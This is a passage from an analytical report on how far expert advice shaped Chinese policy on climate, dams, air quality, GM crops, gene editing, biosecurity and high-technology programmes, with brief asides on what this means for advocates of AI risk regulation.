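On one reading of this evidence, leaders face problems they do not understand and learn from people who do. This fits Zhao's explanation that the system was opened to academics because the party's own channels were slow and biased. It also fits some older cases that the Tsinghua professor Wang Shaoguang recounts in an essay translated by Yang and Jia (2023), in *Formation and functioning of internal reference in six cases*.

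One of these cases is China's first bankruptcy law. In 1984 Cao Siyuan, a researcher at a government think tank, persuaded a delegate to propose such a law to the national legislature. Government lawyers discussed the proposal with ministries at six seminars, and Cao joined the drafting group. When the legislature's Standing Committee reviewed the draft in 1986, 41 of the 50 speakers objected. Cao sent every member his book on the subject and telephoned each of them. That December the committee passed a revised law by 101 votes to none, with nine abstentions. Cao was clearly not telling the legislators what they wanted to hear. But Wang, a prominent figure in the internal report system, chose six successes, and this one dates from a period when the leadership was looking for new economic ideas.

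The other reading is that experts find out what leaders want and supply it. The rewards and the screening both encourage this. Tsai reports that the Central General Office's research staff usually gather information and make recommendations on policies leaders already want to carry out. Mokry could trace only about a quarter of the shifts in two major areas of foreign policy to experts, and in some cases the experts spoke only after the official statement.

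A researcher with access to the files could test the two readings, most usefully by checking who raised the subject first. If experts volunteered reports on loss of control before any leader asked about it, and an instruction followed, that would favour learning. The researcher could also compare the reports that succeeded with those that failed. If leaders learn from experts, some successful reports should contradict what the leader or the responsible ministry had said before. If experts merely supply what leaders already want, success should depend mainly on how well a report matches the latest speeches.

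Some evidence is available without the files. Experts who keep working on a subject after funding and official interest move elsewhere, at some cost to their careers, are probably acting on their own convictions rather than following demand. Disagreement among experts is also informative. In 1984, young economists argued over whether the state should adjust prices gradually or free them, and a third group proposed combining the two. The State Council adopted the combination the following year. The leadership had already put price reform on the agenda, but it seems to have learned from the experts how to carry it out.

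Both readings may therefore be right about different parts of a decision. Leaders mostly choose which problem to address, and experts have more say over how to address it. Similarly, the national committees advise mainly on how to carry out policies.

### What interested witnesses can establish

Interviews are good evidence of routine practices. When officials and scholars separately describe the same quotas and rewards, and documents such as Yinchuan's points scheme support their accounts, there is little reason to doubt them. Interviewees' estimates of their own importance deserve more caution. Some scholars told Zhao that academics may have written up to half of the reports that received instructions in the top-ranking cities. Zhao supports this with a letter from Shenzhen's party office, which thanked universities and research institutes for exceeding their quota by 2,600%. But that figure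 is for reports submitted, so it doesn't show how many received instructions.

Admissions of failure are more credible. The scholar whose second instruction had little effect gained nothing by saying so. But even that scholar knew only what the instruction said and what happened afterwards. An author rarely learns what else the leader was considering, or whether the leader had already decided. Participant observation inside a research institute can likewise show why experts choose a subject, but not why a leader acts on it.

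## When experts changed environment and climate policy, and when they did not

Interviews show how advice reaches leaders, but not whether it changed a particular decision. Process tracing, which reconstructs a decision step by step to test what caused it, can sometimes show whether it did. It works fairly well for environment and climate policy because some of the disputes were public, with one state body opposing another.

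### Guangdong's low-carbon programmes

Chen traced three climate programmes in Guangdong, the industrial province next to Hong Kong. After the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, began asking provinces to experiment with low-carbon development. Provincial officials had regarded climate change as a matter for diplomats, and few knew much about it.

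Scientists at the Guangzhou Institute of Energy Conversion, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, urged Guangdong to apply for the NDRC's low-carbon pilot. They prepared the application and helped officials lobby Beijing, which chose the province in August 2010. Chen does not credit the scientists with that choice, but thinks officials would have struggled to make their case without them.

The officials mainly wanted drafts. When they commissioned a study, they often asked for a full report and a "recommended programme", a first version of the policy document, and they mostly read the programme. Other departments then commented. In one draft, the experts proposed replacing the province's ageing buses. The transport department replied that it was already doing so, and the experts rewrote the passage to reflect that.

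The province's emissions inventory counts its greenhouse gases by source. The figures show how local governments are performing, so the work was too sensitive for private consultancies, and officials gave it to five public institutes they trusted. Some of the experts found Beijing's guidelines too theoretical and worked out their own ways to collect the data. They later defended their figures before a review committee from Beijing. Chen scores the experts' influence on the inventory at five out of five, but the inventory only measures emissions and does not require anyone to cut them.

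The emissions trading scheme did create obligations. Under such a scheme, the government limits total emissions and companies must hold an allowance for each tonne they emit. The NDRC approved seven pilots in October 2011 and gave them less than three years to start, whereas the European Union had taken more than seven years. Guangdong's experts had lobbied for a pilot. They then designed the province's scheme, ran over a hundred training sessions and had it working by December 2013.

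The clearest effect of their advice was a change in how the province allocated emission allowances. Petrochemical companies had received allowances based on their own past emissions, so a recession could change a factory's allowance even if the factory had done nothing to cut pollution. A group of experts proposed using an industry benchmark instead, as the scheme already did for power, cement and steel, and the province adopted the change from 2015.

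Politics limited what the experts could usefully propose. Because officials' own appraisals depended on meeting targets, they asked whether a measure met Beijing's requirements, was achievable and would be finished on time. They seldom commented on its substance. Experts reported to them regularly and adjusted their work in response, so they may have dropped unwelcome ideas before writing them down. In 2014 new officials took over climate policy and turned to a team at Sun Yat-sen University that they knew better, and the institute that had led the early work lost its position.

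The experts clearly influenced the design, since they spoke early and the province adopted their specific proposal for the benchmark. But most of the testimony comes from the experts, and officials already had a strong motive to run the programmes because Beijing wanted them. An earlier failure shows how much that motive mattered. In the early 2000s, the national environment agency promoted a similar trading scheme for sulphur dioxide in more than ten provinces, including Guangdong, but it never became a national system. Chen's interviewees say the agency was too weak to pressure reluctant local officials.

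### The 2060 pledge

In Guangdong, experts helped carry out a goal that others had set. Xi Jinping's pledge at the United Nations on 22 September 2020 is a better test of whether experts can influence the goal itself. Xi said China would aim for carbon neutrality before 2060, meaning it would remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as it emits. According to Bloomberg News' *The secret origins of China's 40-year plan to end carbon emissions* (2020), Xi had never spoken publicly about carbon neutrality before. He had given no hint of such a target when European leaders pressed for one on a call days earlier.

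Climate scientists at Tsinghua University had by then spent more than a year modelling ways to reach net zero. Xie Zhenhua, who oversaw the work, had run the national environment agency, sat on the party's Central Committee and served for years as China's chief climate negotiator. In 2020 he became a special adviser to the environment ministry, and in that role he submitted a proposal to reach net zero by 2060. According to Bloomberg News, the proposal probably reached Xi through Han Zheng, the vice premier who oversaw the ministry. Most people who had helped make earlier climate decisions knew nothing about the proposal.

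The most likely opponents were in the coal industry, which supported tens of millions of jobs. The Tsinghua proposals postponed most of the disruption. Myllyvirta (2020), in *Influential academics reveal how China can achieve its 'carbon neutrality' goal*, calculated that they would let emissions grow by about 1% a year until 2025 and level off until 2030, after which emissions would have to fall by around 4% a year. Two activists who had worked with Xie told Bloomberg News that the gradual start probably reduced resistance, and that an earlier peak in emissions would likely have provoked a backlash.

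A separate Tsinghua team under Zhang Xiliang compared the effects of reaching neutrality by 2050, 2060 and 2070. Myllyvirta says this work appears to have informed the choice of date. If so, the researchers showed leaders the effects of each option, and the leaders chose 2060.

The timing and the 2060 date are consistent with expert influence, although 2060 is a round number that others could have suggested. Xie himself said only, "It seems our proposals had some impact." Xi's motive is harder to assess, because he had already made the environment a personal theme and stood to gain goodwill abroad. It is also unclear whether anyone in the leadership had asked for the modelling. The experts probably made the pledge seem affordable and helped fix its date, but there is much less reason to think they persuaded a reluctant leader. Xie was also not a typical adviser, since few experts have held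 such senior posts.

The pledge began at the lowest level of the ladder of outcomes, as a sentence in a speech. Ministries, local governments and state companies still had to turn it into their own plans, and could weaken it in the process. But Myllyvirta notes that the bureaucracy tends to exceed targets that Xi personally champions.

### The Nu River dams

Stopping something the state already plans to do is different from helping it reach a goal. In 2003 Yunnan province and Huadian, a state-owned power company, were preparing to build 13 dams on the Nu, which flows from Tibet through Yunnan into Myanmar. Yu, Chen and Middleton report that Yunnan expected 2.72 billion yuan a year in extra revenue, including 1 billion for the poor prefecture along the river. Eastern China was short of electricity. The dams would have displaced about 50,000 people, mostly from ethnic minorities.

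The opponents had an ally in the State Environmental Protection Administration, the forerunner of today's environment ministry. On 1 September 2003 a new law gave the agency the power to challenge environmental assessments. Two days later it held an expert forum on the Nu, followed by another in October. It objected that the planners had relied on assessment rules from 1992. The Chinese Academy of Sciences also warned of enormous damage. Wang Yongchen, a radio reporter who had founded an environmental group, got 62 well-known people from science and culture to sign a statement against the dams, and newspapers covered the dispute at length. Objecting was riskier within the prefecture, where an official who said there were other ways to reduce poverty soon lost their post.

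Premier Wen Jiabao suspended the plan in February 2004. *Beijing suspends plan for large dam* (Yardley, 2004) quotes his written instruction, as reported by a Hong Kong newspaper. It called for a careful, scientific decision on projects that had aroused public concern and "with which the environmental protection side disagrees". This suggests that the opposition helped cause the suspension, but Wen cited the existence of a dispute rather than any particular finding about the river. Global Greengrants had funded several of the campaign groups, but its *China Proposed Dam Project Suspended for Now* (2005) acknowledges that Wen did not mention them.

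The dams' supporters then found their own experts. In 2004 Yunnan's power company created a prize worth 800,000 yuan for research at the provincial academy of social sciences. A former president of the academy published a collection of papers in favour of hydropower, which went to provincial leaders. Yu and colleagues argue that this made the dams look like a purely technical question and left less room for public debate.

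Work on the dams continued despite the suspension. Dialogue Earth's *Wen again delays Nu River dam work* reports that the premier had to stop preparations for one of them again in 2009. Huadian kept working on five dams and, according to the campaign group International Rivers (2013), successfully lobbied the State Council to include them in the five-year plan. The next set of energy plans, in 2016, left the five dams out.

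Yu and colleagues credit this partly to a meeting and an open letter that campaigners organised earlier that year. Two of the three work for Green Watershed, one of the groups involved, and their chapter also contains a stronger explanation. Growth had slowed, eastern China had more power than it needed, and Yunnan could not use all the hydropower it already had. Yunnan had also become interested in a national park, although the park's boundaries exclude the river.

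Mongabay's *Asia's longest free-flowing river faces threats of dams and diversions* (2025) describes the Nu as still free-flowing. The Nu is also not among the main rivers that the 2026–2030 plan names for hydropower, as listed in Sxcoal's *China unveils 15th "Five-Year Plan" for new power system*. But officials are clearly still willing to build very large dams in fragile places. The same list includes the lower Yarlung Tsangpo in Tibet, where Premier Li Qiang launched a project in July 2025 that Made in China Journal's *Infrastructure and State-Building* (2025) puts at 1.2 trillion yuan.

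The opposition very probably caused the delay in 2004. Construction was due to begin that year, and most opponents had thought the decision was already made. But the scientists, the agency, the campaigners and the press acted together, so nobody can say how much the science contributed. The agency also had its own motive, which was to use the powers it had just gained. The case led only to a suspension, which a later government could lift, and not to a rule. The power surplus contributed at least as much as advice did to the 2016 decision.

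### Fine particles in the air

Smog in Chinese cities was visible to tens of millions of people, unlike the upper Nu, which few ever saw. The smog's most harmful component is PM2.5, particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across, which lodge in the lungs. In February 2011 the environment ministry published a draft air pollution index that left out PM2.5. Critics quoted in Dialogue Earth's *Clearing the haze* called the omission a political choice because they believed Chinese cities could measure PM2.5.

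A year later the ministry added PM2.5 to the national air quality standard. It had been revising the standard since 2008, but Caixin's *As Air Quality Continues to Improve, What Will Tighter Standards Bring* (2025) attributes the addition to strong public demand in the autumn and winter of 2011. The online campaign of those months mobilised millions of people, and *Microblogging-Based Civic Participation on Environment in China* (Fedorenko and Sun, 2026) found that it was critical to present the smog as a health problem while giving the government credit for its efforts.

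The ministry set an annual limit of 35 micrograms per cubic metre. According to Caixin's *Why China's Air Quality Standards Are Due for an Update* (2025), government analyses suggested that two-thirds of cities would fail it. The failure rate was higher in 2013, when only three of the 74 cities with published data passed and the average was 72 micrograms, according to Tsinghua University's *When the New National Standards Meet the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

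This was a mandatory national standard, a higher rung than the 2060 pledge or the Nu suspension reached. It limits pollution in a city's air rather than emissions from individual factories, so the burden falls first on local governments. Experts supplied its content but do not seem to have been the reason it was adopted. The ministry already knew about PM2.5 when it left the pollutant out, and the limit of 35 was already the World Health Organization (WHO)'s first interim target for heavily polluted countries, whereas the public pressure was new.

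The next revision is a less clear success for researchers than it first appears. In January 2024 a Peking University team suggested a limit of 25 micrograms by 2025, and in December 2025 the ministry proposed the same number, according to Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Air Quality Standards as Beijing Reports Best-Ever Skies* (2026). But 25 is also the WHO's second interim target, so the ministry could easily have chosen it without the Peking University report. The ministry also chose a slower timetable, with a limit of 30 until the end of 2030 and 25 only from 2031. Dialogue Earth's *China's air pollution control enters 'deep water' phase* puts the national average for 2025 at 28, already below the first-stage limit of 30.

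### Environmental groups as experts

Campaigners can also try to become advisers themselves. Greenovation Hub, an independent environmental group in Beijing, did early research on the environmental risks of China's investments abroad. It interviewed members of the Green Finance Committee, an expert body drawn from the central bank, financial regulators and large banks, and presented its findings to them in the interviews. In 2017 green investment abroad was high on the government's agenda. The group joined the committee's governing body and then a task force that was drafting an initiative on managing these environmental risks. There it wrote the section on the Paris Agreement and suggested changes to the main text, and the final version included some of those changes. Greenovation Hub's staff say that proposals from outside such networks rarely get policymakers' attention.

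The same contacts did not help in 2020, when Greenovation Hub and several other groups studied the coal power plants China was building abroad. Officials and experts in the network rejected the groups' recommendations. The staff say that the research contained nothing controversial but that the authorities considered the subject harmful to China's image. In 2021 China announced that it would stop building new coal plants abroad.

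The people who received the groups' research turned it down, but the policy followed a year after the groups gave their advice. An outsider who saw only the dates would probably count this as a success, and the groups may have had some delayed effect. The case suggests that access to an expert network helps a group most when its aims already match the state's, and that this match can change from year to year.

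### What separated success from failure

The table compares the four main decisions on the conditions that might explain them.

| Decision | Harm people could see | Agency that gained | Cost to growth | Leaders' prior wish to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guangdong's carbon trading, 2013 | Little | The NDRC, and provincial officials with targets to meet | Limited, since companies got some allowances free | Strong |
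| Nu River suspension, 2004 | None yet | The environment agency | High for Yunnan, small for the country | Some |
| Fine-particle standard, 2012 | Severe | The environment ministry | High, but spread over years | Unclear |
| 2060 pledge, 2020 | Some, such as floods | Unclear | Very high, but mostly after 2030 | Probable |

Decisions could go ahead without much visible harm, as three of them did. Visible harm mattered most for the fine-particle standard, where the ministry changed its position within a year although the science and the costs had stayed much the same. This was also the only case in which the state adopted a mandatory national standard.

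Having an agency with something to gain seems to help experts change policy, but only if that agency has power or finds allies. The NDRC could make provinces compete to run a carbon market, while the environment agency could not get them to take sulphur trading seriously. In the Nu River dispute, the same weak agency succeeded for a time because scientists and the press made the issue too public for the premier to ignore.

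Whether a leader already wanted a policy is the hardest condition to judge, because outsiders often infer it from the decision they are trying to explain. Xi's silence on carbon neutrality before September 2020 could mean that the experts changed his mind, or that he had been waiting for a plan that looked feasible.

The most consistent pattern across the cases is that the government followed expert advice when the cost was limited, fell mainly on one province or came later. It dropped the dams from the national plans once there was surplus power, and its 2060 plan left the steepest emissions cuts to the 2030s and beyond. Four well-documented cases cannot establish a rule, and less public failures may have left no record.

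Experts who warn of catastrophic AI risk will struggle to meet the first of these conditions, because nobody has yet seen the harm they are trying to prevent. They may be able to do more about the cost. A requirement that applies only to models more capable than any Chinese developer has built would cost the industry little at first, and officials might accept it more readily than one that delays the next release.

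## When experts changed biotechnology policy, and when they did not

Chinese experts' disputes over biotechnology are a closer parallel to the dispute over catastrophic AI risk than smog is, because they have mostly been about harms that had not happened yet. Smog was visible, and scientists could measure its effects on people.

### How scientists won support for modified crops

China's work on genetically modified (GM) crops began with expert advice. A publication from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, credits several prominent scientists with persuading Deng Xiaoping in the 1980s that China must not miss out on biotechnology. In 1992 China became the first country to commercialise a GM plant, a virus-resistant tobacco. Five years later it approved Bt cotton, which carries a bacterial gene that makes the plant poisonous to bollworms. *Global Regulation of Genetically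 Modified Crops Amid the Gene Edited Crop Boom* notes that approval took only two years, mainly because GM crops were not yet controversial anywhere.

The Ministry of Agriculture approved new crops on the recommendation of a national biosafety committee. Keeley (2003) interviewed scientists and officials about this committee between 2001 and 2003 for *Regulating biotechnology in China*. The committee had 56 technical experts and met twice a year. The environment agency had one seat, and a member estimated that only about ten of the experts were ecologists. Critics inside and outside the committee complained that biotechnologists dominated it, and that some of them were judging a technology they wanted to sell. One influential member also sat on the body that allocated biotechnology research funds, worked in the same institute as the inventor of China's Bt cotton, and was a director of the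 company commercialising it. He told Keeley that he tried to get policymakers to speed up commercialisation.

Keeley did not accuse anyone of misconduct, and officials said members stayed off the subcommittees handling applications they had a link to. *Initiating the commercialization of genetically modified staple crops in China* (Mu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes today's committee as a purely technical body of independent experts. The membership may have changed over the past two decades, but a committee without officials can still lean heavily towards one discipline.

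The committee's decisions also suited the ministry's industrial aims. Regulators repeatedly refused to let the American company Monsanto sell its Bt cotton in the provinces along the Yangtze, arguing that bollworms there breed more often each season and would develop resistance faster. They then let a Chinese company sell its own Bt cotton in Hubei, one of those provinces, on the grounds that it contained a second protective gene. An entomologist at a state institute told Keeley that the second gene probably did nothing in the field. A committee member said that biotechnologists wanted strict rules to keep out foreign products and did not see biosafety as a serious problem.

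### The certificates of 2009 and the backlash

On 17 August 2009 the ministry issued safety certificates for two types of Bt rice and for a maize that helps livestock digest phosphorus, but it did not announce them until November. Jia reports in *Let's talk about biotech* that 120 academics signed a petition in March 2010 asking the ministry to withdraw the certificates. The signatories, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, argued that planting a modified staple food would threaten national security. The Zhigong Party, one of China's minor legal parties, called for caution at the advisory assembly in Beijing. When critics asked why the ministry had waited three months, Zhang Qifa, the scientist who had developed the rice, replied that approvals were part of the ministry's regular work, "so why should it be widely publicised?"

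The secrecy did a lot of damage. Jin, Schaub and colleagues (2022), in *Does China have a public debate on genetically modified organisms?*, report that the public did not know who sat on the committee, and that the ministry released the rice's test results only five years later. People also had reason to doubt that officials could control the crop. In 2005 Greenpeace had tested 25 rice samples from Hubei and found modified rice in 19, although it was still supposed to be experimental. Then in 2012 a scandal over a nutrition test led to three researchers losing their posts. Researchers had fed Chinese schoolchildren "golden rice", which is modified to contain more vitamin A, without properly explaining what it was.

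The opposition also included a celebrity, the former state television presenter Cui Yongyuan. He spent a million yuan on a documentary about GM food in the United States and released it in March 2014, as the advisory assembly was meeting. Cui was a member of the assembly and submitted several proposals against GM crops. Some activists called leading biotechnologists American agents because they had studied or worked in the United States.

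Mu and colleagues say that the ministry stopped issuing new certificates from 2010 to 2013 to ease public concern and keep society stable. The rice certificates expired in August 2014, which made the rice illegal to grow. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* records that the ministry renewed them the following January. Even after the renewal, farmers could not legally plant the rice commercially.

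### Why the committee's approval did not settle the matter

A developer with a safety certificate still needed approval for each crop variety, then licences to produce and sell the seed. The petitioners had mistaken the certificates for permission to plant. China's procedures for approving varieties had no provisions for any GM crop except cotton, and Mu and colleagues call this gap the main reason that some certified crops never reached farmers. But the gap is a better explanation of how the crops were delayed than of why the delay lasted so long, because the ministry could have written the missing provisions at any time.

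The committee's assessment also covered only whether the rice would harm people or the environment, while many opponents cared more about whether foreign companies would end up controlling China's seeds. Xi Jinping shared that worry. *Central–Local Relations in China* (Zhang and Wu, 2023) quotes a December 2013 speech on rural policy in which Xi said that China must "boldly research and innovate" and dominate the technology, while exercising caution. In Morgan's article for the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, an industry analyst said that Chinese companies would have to profit directly before the government changed its policy.

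Some local officials also had money at stake. Heilongjiang, China's top soybean-producing province, banned the growing, processing and sale of GM crops in December 2016, a few months after the State Council had set a target of commercialising GM maize and soybeans by 2020. Its farmers grew conventional soybeans, which could fetch over 1,000 yuan a tonne more than imported GM ones. State newspapers criticised the ban, but Zhang and Wu argue that the province reduced its political risk by presenting it as carrying out Xi's own policy on green development. ISAAA's *Economists Analyze China's GE Crop Commercialization Dilemma* (2022) summarises work by economists who similarly attribute the national delay to the government's attempts to balance conflicting interests.

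Planting finally began with small trials of maize and soybeans in 2021. The ministry filled the gap in its variety rules the next year. In December 2023 it approved 37 varieties of GM maize and 14 of soybeans, its first such approvals for staple food crops, according to Asia Society's *China's Genetically Modified Dilemma*. Seed industry insiders and analysts quoted by Malaya (2025) expected the area under GM maize to grow from about 670,000 hectares in 2024 to around 3 million in 2025. By November 2026 the ministry had approved 219 GM maize varieties, 59 of them that year, according to the seed company Dabeinong, as reported in 每日经济新闻's *大北农：全国累计通过审定的转基因玉米品种中，使用公司性状的品种占比约60.73%* (2026). Dabeinong's genetic traits are in 133 of them. Another seed company, 康农种业 (2026), still warned investors that sales would depend on the pace of policy and on whether farmers accepted the seed.

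The pro-GM scientists' results on the four tests are mixed. They spoke decades before the planting, which proves little. Their wording probably survives in the technical rules. In 2022, for example, the ministry decided that once a particular genetic insertion had a certificate, new varieties bred from it could skip another evaluation. That sounds like a specialist's idea, although seed companies also wanted it. The scientists do poorly on the motive test because the ministry ran many of the institutes that developed the crops and needed little persuading. The testimony comes from a manager in the ministry's biosafety office, who told Keeley that the job was to weigh the committee's recommendations against social, economic and legal factors.

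The scientists had the ministry's support, a generous research budget and a formal finding of safety, but they still waited more than a decade for planting to begin. The changes around 2021 were mostly outside their control. Livestock farmers needed more feed, China wanted to import less of it, domestic seed companies had products ready, and public hostility had eased. Mu and colleagues attribute the easing of hostility partly to the government's publicity campaign, and scientists did much of the campaign's work.

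The opponents' success is just as hard to credit to expertise. The petition and widespread public anger both came before the ministry's pause, and the ministry said its concern was stability. The 120 scholars may have helped start the dispute without persuading anyone in the ministry that the rice was dangerous.

### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment as dangerous and medically unnecessary.

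Chinese ethicists had addressed this kind of work long before. In 2001 the ethics committee of a genome research centre in Shanghai proposed guidelines for research on human embryos. In December 2003 the science and health ministries issued ethical principles that barred researchers from growing genetically modified human embryos for more than 14 days and from implanting research embryos in a person or any other animal. Rules for fertility clinics from the same year banned genetic changes to embryos for reproduction. In 2015 the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-hosted an international summit whose organisers called it irresponsible to edit embryos for pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

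These rules carried few penalties. Under the health ministry's 2016 rules on ethics review, a hospital that ran studies without an ethics committee and ignored an order to set one up could be fined at most 30,000 yuan. Investigators in Guangdong later found that He Jiankui had forged his ethics approval.

Within a day of the announcement, 122 Chinese scientists signed a statement that called the experiment crazy and demanded quick legislation. In May 2019 four bioethicists, Lei Ruipeng, Zhai Xiaomei, Zhu Wei and Qiu Renzong, published more detailed proposals in *Nature*. They wanted clearer rules with serious penalties, a national register of clinical trials using such technologies, and closer monitoring of fertility clinics and gene-editing centres. They also asked for better ethics training and for action against discrimination towards disabled people.

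On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. The charge was practising medicine without a licence, because no law made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. That charge might not have applied to a licensed doctor who did the same thing.

The table shows the main provisions that followed.

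| Provision | In force from | What it does | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Code, Article 1009 | 1 January 2021 | Requires research on human genes and embryos to follow the law, and forbids it to endanger health, violate ethics or harm the public interest | None of its own |
| Criminal Law, Article 336-1 | 1 March 2021 | Makes it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, or an edited or cloned animal embryo in a person | Up to three years in prison and a fine in serious cases; three to seven years and a fine in especially serious ones |
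| Ethics review rules for life science and medical research involving people | February 2023 | Extends compulsory review beyond hospitals to universities and research institutes | Refers to other laws |
| Trial measures for science and technology ethics review | 1 December 2023 | Requires a second expert review of high-risk work, including basic research that alters embryos' genes and some AI research | Refers to other laws |

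Comparing drafts of the Civil Code roughly separates the effect of the scandal from that of the advice. The legislature's Standing Committee discussed a first draft of the relevant part in August 2018, three months before He's announcement, and it had no clause on gene research. The second draft, in April 2019, had one. Ethicists had been publishing on the subject for most of two decades, so the scandal, rather than their advice, can explain why the clause appeared between those two drafts.

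The wording of the criminal offence suggests a source other than the He Jiankui scandal. He implanted edited embryos in women, but Article 336-1 also covers cloned embryos and implantation in animals, which a response to the scandal alone would not have needed. The 2003 principles had already named cloned and genetically modified embryos and banned implanting them in "a person or any other animal". The drafters seem to have taken this old ethical rule and added a prison sentence. They might have got the idea from foreign laws instead, and without a drafter's account nobody can be sure.

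Expert advice again does little to explain why the government acted. The experiment embarrassed the government abroad, and officials declared it illegal within days, well before the bioethicists published their proposals. Those proposals had a more limited effect. The 2023 trial measures require institutions to register their ethics committees and high-risk projects on a national platform. This resembles the register the four bioethicists had asked for, but many officials could have had the same idea independently.

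Policymaking also slowed as the scandal faded. In February 2019 the health ministry published a draft State Council regulation on new biomedical technologies that included heavy fines. The premier signed the final version only in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 May 2026, more than seven years after the twins' birth became public.

### Laboratory accidents and the Biosecurity Law

Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses are probably the closest parallel to catastrophic AI risk. Serious accidents are rare, but one could harm people far from the laboratory, and the people who best understand the danger also do the work.

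In 2004, researchers at a national virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, a severe respiratory disease, in the laboratory. The outbreak infected nine people and killed the mother of one of the researchers. Experts had already set out much of what a safe laboratory should do in a technical standard that the health ministry issued in December 2002. In November 2004, about seven months after the outbreak, the State Council issued a binding regulation that graded pathogens and laboratories by risk and required official approval for the most dangerous experiments.

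A general law took far longer. In 2003 officials at the environment agency told Keeley they would soon have a national biosafety law, which would rank above the agriculture ministry's rules on GM crops. A Monsanto employee said the agriculture ministry was totally against the law. It did not appear, and the agency was too weak to push it through.

The legislature eventually adopted the Biosecurity Law on 17 October 2020, and it took effect on 15 April 2021. Its Chinese title could equally be translated as "Biosafety Law". It covers much more than the environment agency had wanted, including epidemics, laboratories, bioterrorism and the genetic data of Chinese citizens. The law divides biotechnology research into high-, medium- and low-risk classes. Only organisations legally established in China may do work in the upper two classes, and they must get official approval or file a record of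 the work. Individuals may not buy or own equipment and biological agents on a control list. Anyone who carries out banned biotechnology research faces a fine of one to ten million yuan, or 10 to 20 times their illegal earnings if those earnings reach one million yuan. The people responsible can be banned from the field for life.

Covid-19 raised the priority of a biosecurity law that was already in draft. The Standing Committee gave the draft its first reading in October 2019, before doctors had reported any cases. On 14 February 2020 Xi called for biosecurity to become part of the national security system and for the law to be passed quickly. Legislators passed it eight months later, and it also followed He's experiment.

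Evidence of expert influence is weaker here than for the embryo offence. Experts and the environment agency clearly came first, by about 17 years, but they had asked for something narrower. The risk classes resemble the levels long used to grade laboratories, which suggests specialists helped with the content, but those levels are standard worldwide and so don't point to any particular adviser. By the spring of 2020, the leadership also had an overwhelming motive to act. Article 12 does give experts a permanent role by requiring the national biosecurity coordination body to set up an expert committee and ministries to create their own. This guarantees experts a hearing, but the sponsoring agencies choose the members.

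### The Tianjin guidelines

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists, are much more clearly the work of academics. Researchers at Tianjin University led the drafting. In 2021 they finished the text with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of scientific academies, after consulting scientists from about 20 countries. The ten guidelines include considering how others might misuse one's work, weighing the risks before publishing results, and training students in biosecurity. The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed them in July 2021.

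Even here the state acted first. In 2015, China proposed a model code of conduct for biologists to the other members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning biological weapons. It proposed the code again with Pakistan the next year, and the foreign ministry supported the Tianjin academics' early work. The timing suggests that the academics were responding to a request from the ministry, which had a diplomatic motive for making it. The academics had a great deal of influence over the wording, since they and their foreign partners wrote the document.

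The experts' success was limited to the text of the guidelines. China promoted them at the treaty's review conference in late 2022, but the member states did not adopt them, and they remain voluntary. They may still influence training and university policies, which is what one can reasonably expect of a code of conduct. But the foreign ministry had much more use for an internationally respected code than for a domestic rule. The health, science and agriculture ministries would have been responsible for making the code binding in China, and no accident had forced them to act on it.

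### What a scandal adds to advice already on the shelf

In the embryo and SARS cases, a scandal or accident prompted officials to turn existing expert advice into binding rules. Until then, the advice was a guideline or technical standard that officials had little reason to enforce. Afterwards they needed to act quickly, and using an existing text saved time and reduced the risk of writing unworkable rules. The advice shaped some of the rules' content, but their speed and legal force came mostly from the scandal or accident.

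A scandal also narrows what officials want to fix. The new criminal offence covers implanting embryos, the act that had shocked people. Officials responded more slowly and less forcefully to the bioethicists' wider concerns, such as how well hospitals' ethics committees work in practice, and none of the four provisions addresses discrimination against disabled people. The ban was probably also easier to adopt because no Chinese industry depended on implanting edited embryos, so it hurt almost nobody. The agriculture ministry had more to lose from its pause on GM crops, and it ended the pause after a few years.

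Public anger can also work against experts. The golden rice scandal made it harder for biotechnologists to get approved crops into the fields, even though it involved a different modification of rice and a failure of consent rather than safety. Their opponents did not need a draft rule, because the ministry could satisfy them by doing nothing. Experts who want a new rule have a harder task and need a draft ready.

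An AI accident in China would probably have similarly uneven effects on policy. If someone used a Chinese model to help make a pathogen, a requirement that experts had already drafted to test models for such knowledge might become binding within a year or two. The same experts' advice about loss of control could easily go unadopted.

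## Scientists' advice on the 863 programme, birth limits and nuclear testing

Ministries and provinces made most decisions on dams, crops and laboratories, but scientists have also advised on decisions that only the top leaders could make. After Mao died in 1976, scientists helped decide whether China would fund a national high-technology programme, how many children couples could have, and when the country would stop testing nuclear weapons.

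### The letter of March 1986

On 3 March 1986, four senior scientists sent Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, a proposal for keeping up with strategic high technology abroad. Wang Daheng, an optics specialist, had drafted it, and it had gone through more than a month of revisions. The co-signers were Wang Ganchang, a nuclear physicist; Chen Fangyun, a radio electronics expert; and Yang Jiachi, who worked on spacecraft and automatic control. According to *863计划* (Liu, 2019), Deng instructed officials in writing two days later to decide quickly. The government announced a programme that November and called it 863, after the year and month of the proposal.

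Few Chinese policies follow a piece of advice as closely as 863 did, but Deng had been moving in this direction for years. In 1978 he had called science and technology a productive force, a Marxist term for what drives an economy. By 1985 he expected ten to fifteen years of peace, and he was cutting a million people from the armed forces and moving money into technology and civilian industry. In *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"*, a history of China's neutron bomb, Ray (2015) treats 863 as part of that shift and credits Deng with starting it. Foreign governments had given him another reason to act. The United States had its "Star Wars" missile defence programme, Europe had a joint research programme called Eureka, and Japan had a ten-year plan for science.

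The programme's contents don't show who was behind it. Ray lists its fields as lasers, space, biotechnology, information technology, automation, energy and advanced materials. Several were close to the signatories' own fields, so the signatories may have influenced the list, but lasers and space were also central to Star Wars. The letter probably explains why the decision came in March 1986, and it gave Deng a proposal he could approve at once. It is much less likely to have given him the ambition behind the programme. As with internal reports, little is known about the letters that failed.

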